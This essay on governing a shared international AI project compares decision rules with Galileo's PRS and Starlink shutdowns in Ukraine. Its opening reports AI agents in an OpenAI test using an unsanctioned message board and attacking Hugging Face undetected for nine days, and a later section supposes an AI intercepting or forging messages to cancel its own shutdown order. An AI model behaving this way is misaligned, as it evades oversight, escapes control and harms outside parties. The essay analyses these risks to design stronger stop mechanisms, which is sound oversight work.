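Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). In a summary with the same title, the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

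The time between the start of an attack and the end of it can be written as

T = d + v + e,

where d is the time it takes to notice the attack and find its source, v the time to decide, and e the time to carry out the order. In July, d was nine days. If the project had belonged to 27 governments, one official might have decided in two hours and an extraordinary meeting of ministers in two days. The order would have come on 20 or 22 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, so neither rule would have prevented any of it.

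A faster decision rule would also not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The break-in was still two weeks away, which left time even for a meeting of 27 ministers, but the people who saw the alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

It is easy to say afterwards which alert mattered, since security staff see many that come to nothing. But they do not have to be sure. Stopping makes sense whenever

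p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the alert is real, L the harm if it is, and C the cost of stopping. With invented figures, if a day's pause costs €1 million and an escape costs €100 million, staff should pause the test at any chance above 1%. For Galileo's open signals, C is enormous, because billions of devices use them, and that is a good reason to reserve the decision for governments. For an internal test C is small, so the authority to stop it belongs with the staff on call.

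Fast political decisions would still matter if an attack continued after its discovery, as a theft of weights or a spreading intrusion could. OpenAI took three days to shut down most of the models it suspected and nine to find the last, without having to ask any government first. A unanimous vote before each step would have made this take longer. Fast decisions would also matter more if monitoring improved. If staff could trace an attack to its source within an hour, a meeting that took 48 hours to arrange would account for 98% of the delay before an order.

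In the Hugging Face break-in, duties to report might have helped more than decision rules. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies compared their evidence on 20 July. The EU's rules require governments and agencies to tell the High Representative about a threat immediately, so that reports from different places reach the same office. A shared AI project could require the same of its members and ask outside companies to report voluntarily.

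### An operator bound to obey

A duty to obey like EUSPA's would prevent the operator of a shared AI from delaying a shutdown because it would lose money.

Forethought would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. All three are American-owned. If the members ordered such a company to stop and Washington ordered it to continue, its managers would face fines or prison for disobeying Washington but only a contract dispute for disobeying the members. EUSPA has less of this problem because it is an EU body, though its contractors are national companies too.

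Strict obedience is also more dangerous with an AI than with a navigation system. A wrongful order to EUSPA can at worst disrupt a service people rely on, whereas a wrongful order to an AI could turn it against a member state or a country's own citizens, and engineers who refused to carry it out would be one of the last obstacles. The operator could therefore be required to carry out any authorised order to stop the AI immediately, but to check the members' votes before carrying out an order to expand what the AI may do.

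Unlike a satellite, an advanced AI might interfere with an order to stop it. By the time governments needed to give that order, the AI might be doing much of the operator's work, including monitoring, messages and software updates. It might then see the order first, or forge a convincing message cancelling it. A short list of people who may give urgent orders, like the EU's for Galileo, would make a forgery easier to detect. An AI project would also need a way to send orders that bypasses the AI, such as a telephone line to a guard who can cut the power.

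### Computing centres on somebody's territory

A shared AI runs in data centres, so a host government that objects to a shutdown order can use its police to keep the machines running. Galileo's satellites are different because no state controls them by holding the territory beneath them.

To prevent one country from seizing the project, Forethought proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that turn off the data centres. The paper does not settle whether one country could use a switch alone.

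A manual shutdown switch may fail in a seizure, because soldiers who control the building can disconnect it before anyone presses it. A safer design would make the machines stop unless they received a new permission, say once a day, signed by at least six founders. A government that took over a centre could then use it for a day at most, unless it could break the chips' protection. This applies the principle of the PRS keys to the chips instead of the model, and it would restore some of the control that the founders lose once the weights are readable. It would not stop anyone from running weights already copied to other machines.

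Putting the work in one place would make command simpler. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, on what a true CERN model would require, counts CERN's single location among its strengths. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories, make a similar case for a treaty-based public centre. With one site, engineers could stop everything at once and guards would have only one place to protect. But the members would depend heavily on the host government, which a physics laboratory can accept more easily than a project with military uses.

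The opposite design is a network of centres that members own. It would have the same limit that the Council accepted for national radars, which the Council can direct only through the governments that own them. Members could vote to stop the AI, but each could then stop its own part at its own pace.

### Command by a single owner

Satellite internet in Ukraine shows the alternative to command by committee. The American company SpaceX runs Starlink, a commercial service, and Starshield, a related service built for governments and armed forces. Ukraine's military uses both to control drones. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, connections began to fail without warning on equipment moving faster than about 160 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *'This cannot be a coincidence'* reported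 that, according to Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps, one of the corps' drone units had to cancel missions the same day.

Nobody has established who gave the order. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said that SpaceX had imposed the limit and linked it to American pressure on Ukraine, but he gave no evidence. SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, replied that the American government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits come from the military and "ultimately" the president. Sega's *Ограниченията на Starlink за Украйна паднаха* (2026), a Bulgarian report, reproduces Musk's post.

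The end of the restriction was as unclear as its origin. A Bloomberg source said on 15 October that service was back, but UNN's *SpaceX restricted Ukraine's access to satellite communications at the borders* (2026) reported an American institute's view that this was still uncertain on 17 October. President Trump said on 22 October that the problem was solved, but Ukrainian officials contradicted him the next day. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed normal service on 24 October.

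An earlier case has a clearer chain of command. Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* cites three people who said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, and a Ukrainian official said an encirclement of Russian troops failed as a result. The three people believed Musk feared a Russian nuclear response. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

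If the account is right, one man made a decision about nuclear risk for two countries at war, and his employees carried it out. He may have judged the risk correctly. The users had no way to question the decision, and nobody had to confirm it later. Under the EU's rules, the High Representative would have had to tell 27 governments at once, and her order would have expired after four weeks.

Those rules protect members better than outsiders. Ukraine would have had no vote on a Galileo instruction either, and the EU has delayed satellite images without naming all the areas or explaining when the delays began. Still, unanimity gives an outside user with access some security, because one friendly government can prevent the Council from cutting it off for longer than four weeks. That security may be one benefit to Ukraine of joining the EU's GOVSATCOM service. The Commission was negotiating this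 during the restrictions, according to UNN's *EU is negotiating Ukraine's association with its satellite communications system* (2026).

Unlike in the two Ukrainian cases, a lead country in an AI project would probably want to be the single owner. In October the complaint was about speed limits on drones. If an AI ran a country's cyber defences or hospitals, an overnight restriction by the owner could do much more harm, and the countries that depended on it might have no other supplier.

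### Unanimity, majority or a lead state

Governments have good reasons to insist on unanimity before they pool something as powerful as an advanced AI. They would have more to fear from their partners than with the PRS, because in a quarrel the partners could turn the AI against a member as well as switch it off. Small countries have the most to gain from unanimity, since they would have little influence under weighted voting. Intelsat's history also gives some support for unanimity, because its members took most decisions that way although the rules did not require it. But they may have agreed so readily because everyone knew how a vote would end, in which case unanimity worked only because members could vote without it.

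The difficulty grows with the number of members. Suppose that each government supports a sensible proposal with probability p, independently of the others.

| Rule | p = 95% | p = 98% |
|---|---|---|
| All of 27 governments | 25% | 58% |
| All of 9 governments | 63% | 83% |
| 6 of 9 governments | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Governments persuade and pay one another, so their decisions are not independent, and all 27 eventually agreed on the Gulf of Oman images. But that took 48 days, and an adversary needs to win over only one government to block a decision. Petropoulos and colleagues point to Russia's veto in the United Nations, and want the project to be able to suspend or expel a member that deliberately obstructs it.

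The case for a lead state rests mainly on feasibility. Forethought argues that the United States is so far ahead that it would join only a project it largely controlled, and that the realistic alternative is an American AI that the allies have no say over. An American majority would also allow faster decisions. The allies would still have a say on the largest questions and would keep their switches in the computing centres.

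This bargain may turn out worse for AI than it did for Intelsat. The allies accepted American dominance in 1964 because they were promised new negotiations, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. They expected the American technical lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that an American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make Washington less willing to give up control. The 2026 draft treaty promises a permanent settlement within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner, but by then the lead state might no longer need its partners.

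Much of the disagreement comes from treating all decisions alike. If governments deadlock over Galileo, the service keeps running, which is usually the cautious outcome. Keeping an AI running when it behaves dangerously is risky, so a rule requiring nine or 27 governments to agree before anyone could stop it would be the wrong one to copy. It would be much easier to defend requiring nearly all of them to agree before the project published a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

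If the threshold for stopping is low, a member could halt the project to extract money or to help a rival company at home. A short limit on each pause would reduce the temptation. The treaty might let each founder pause the system alone for three days, and for longer only with the support of others. It would also have to cap how often one government could do this, since a government could otherwise keep renewing its pause.
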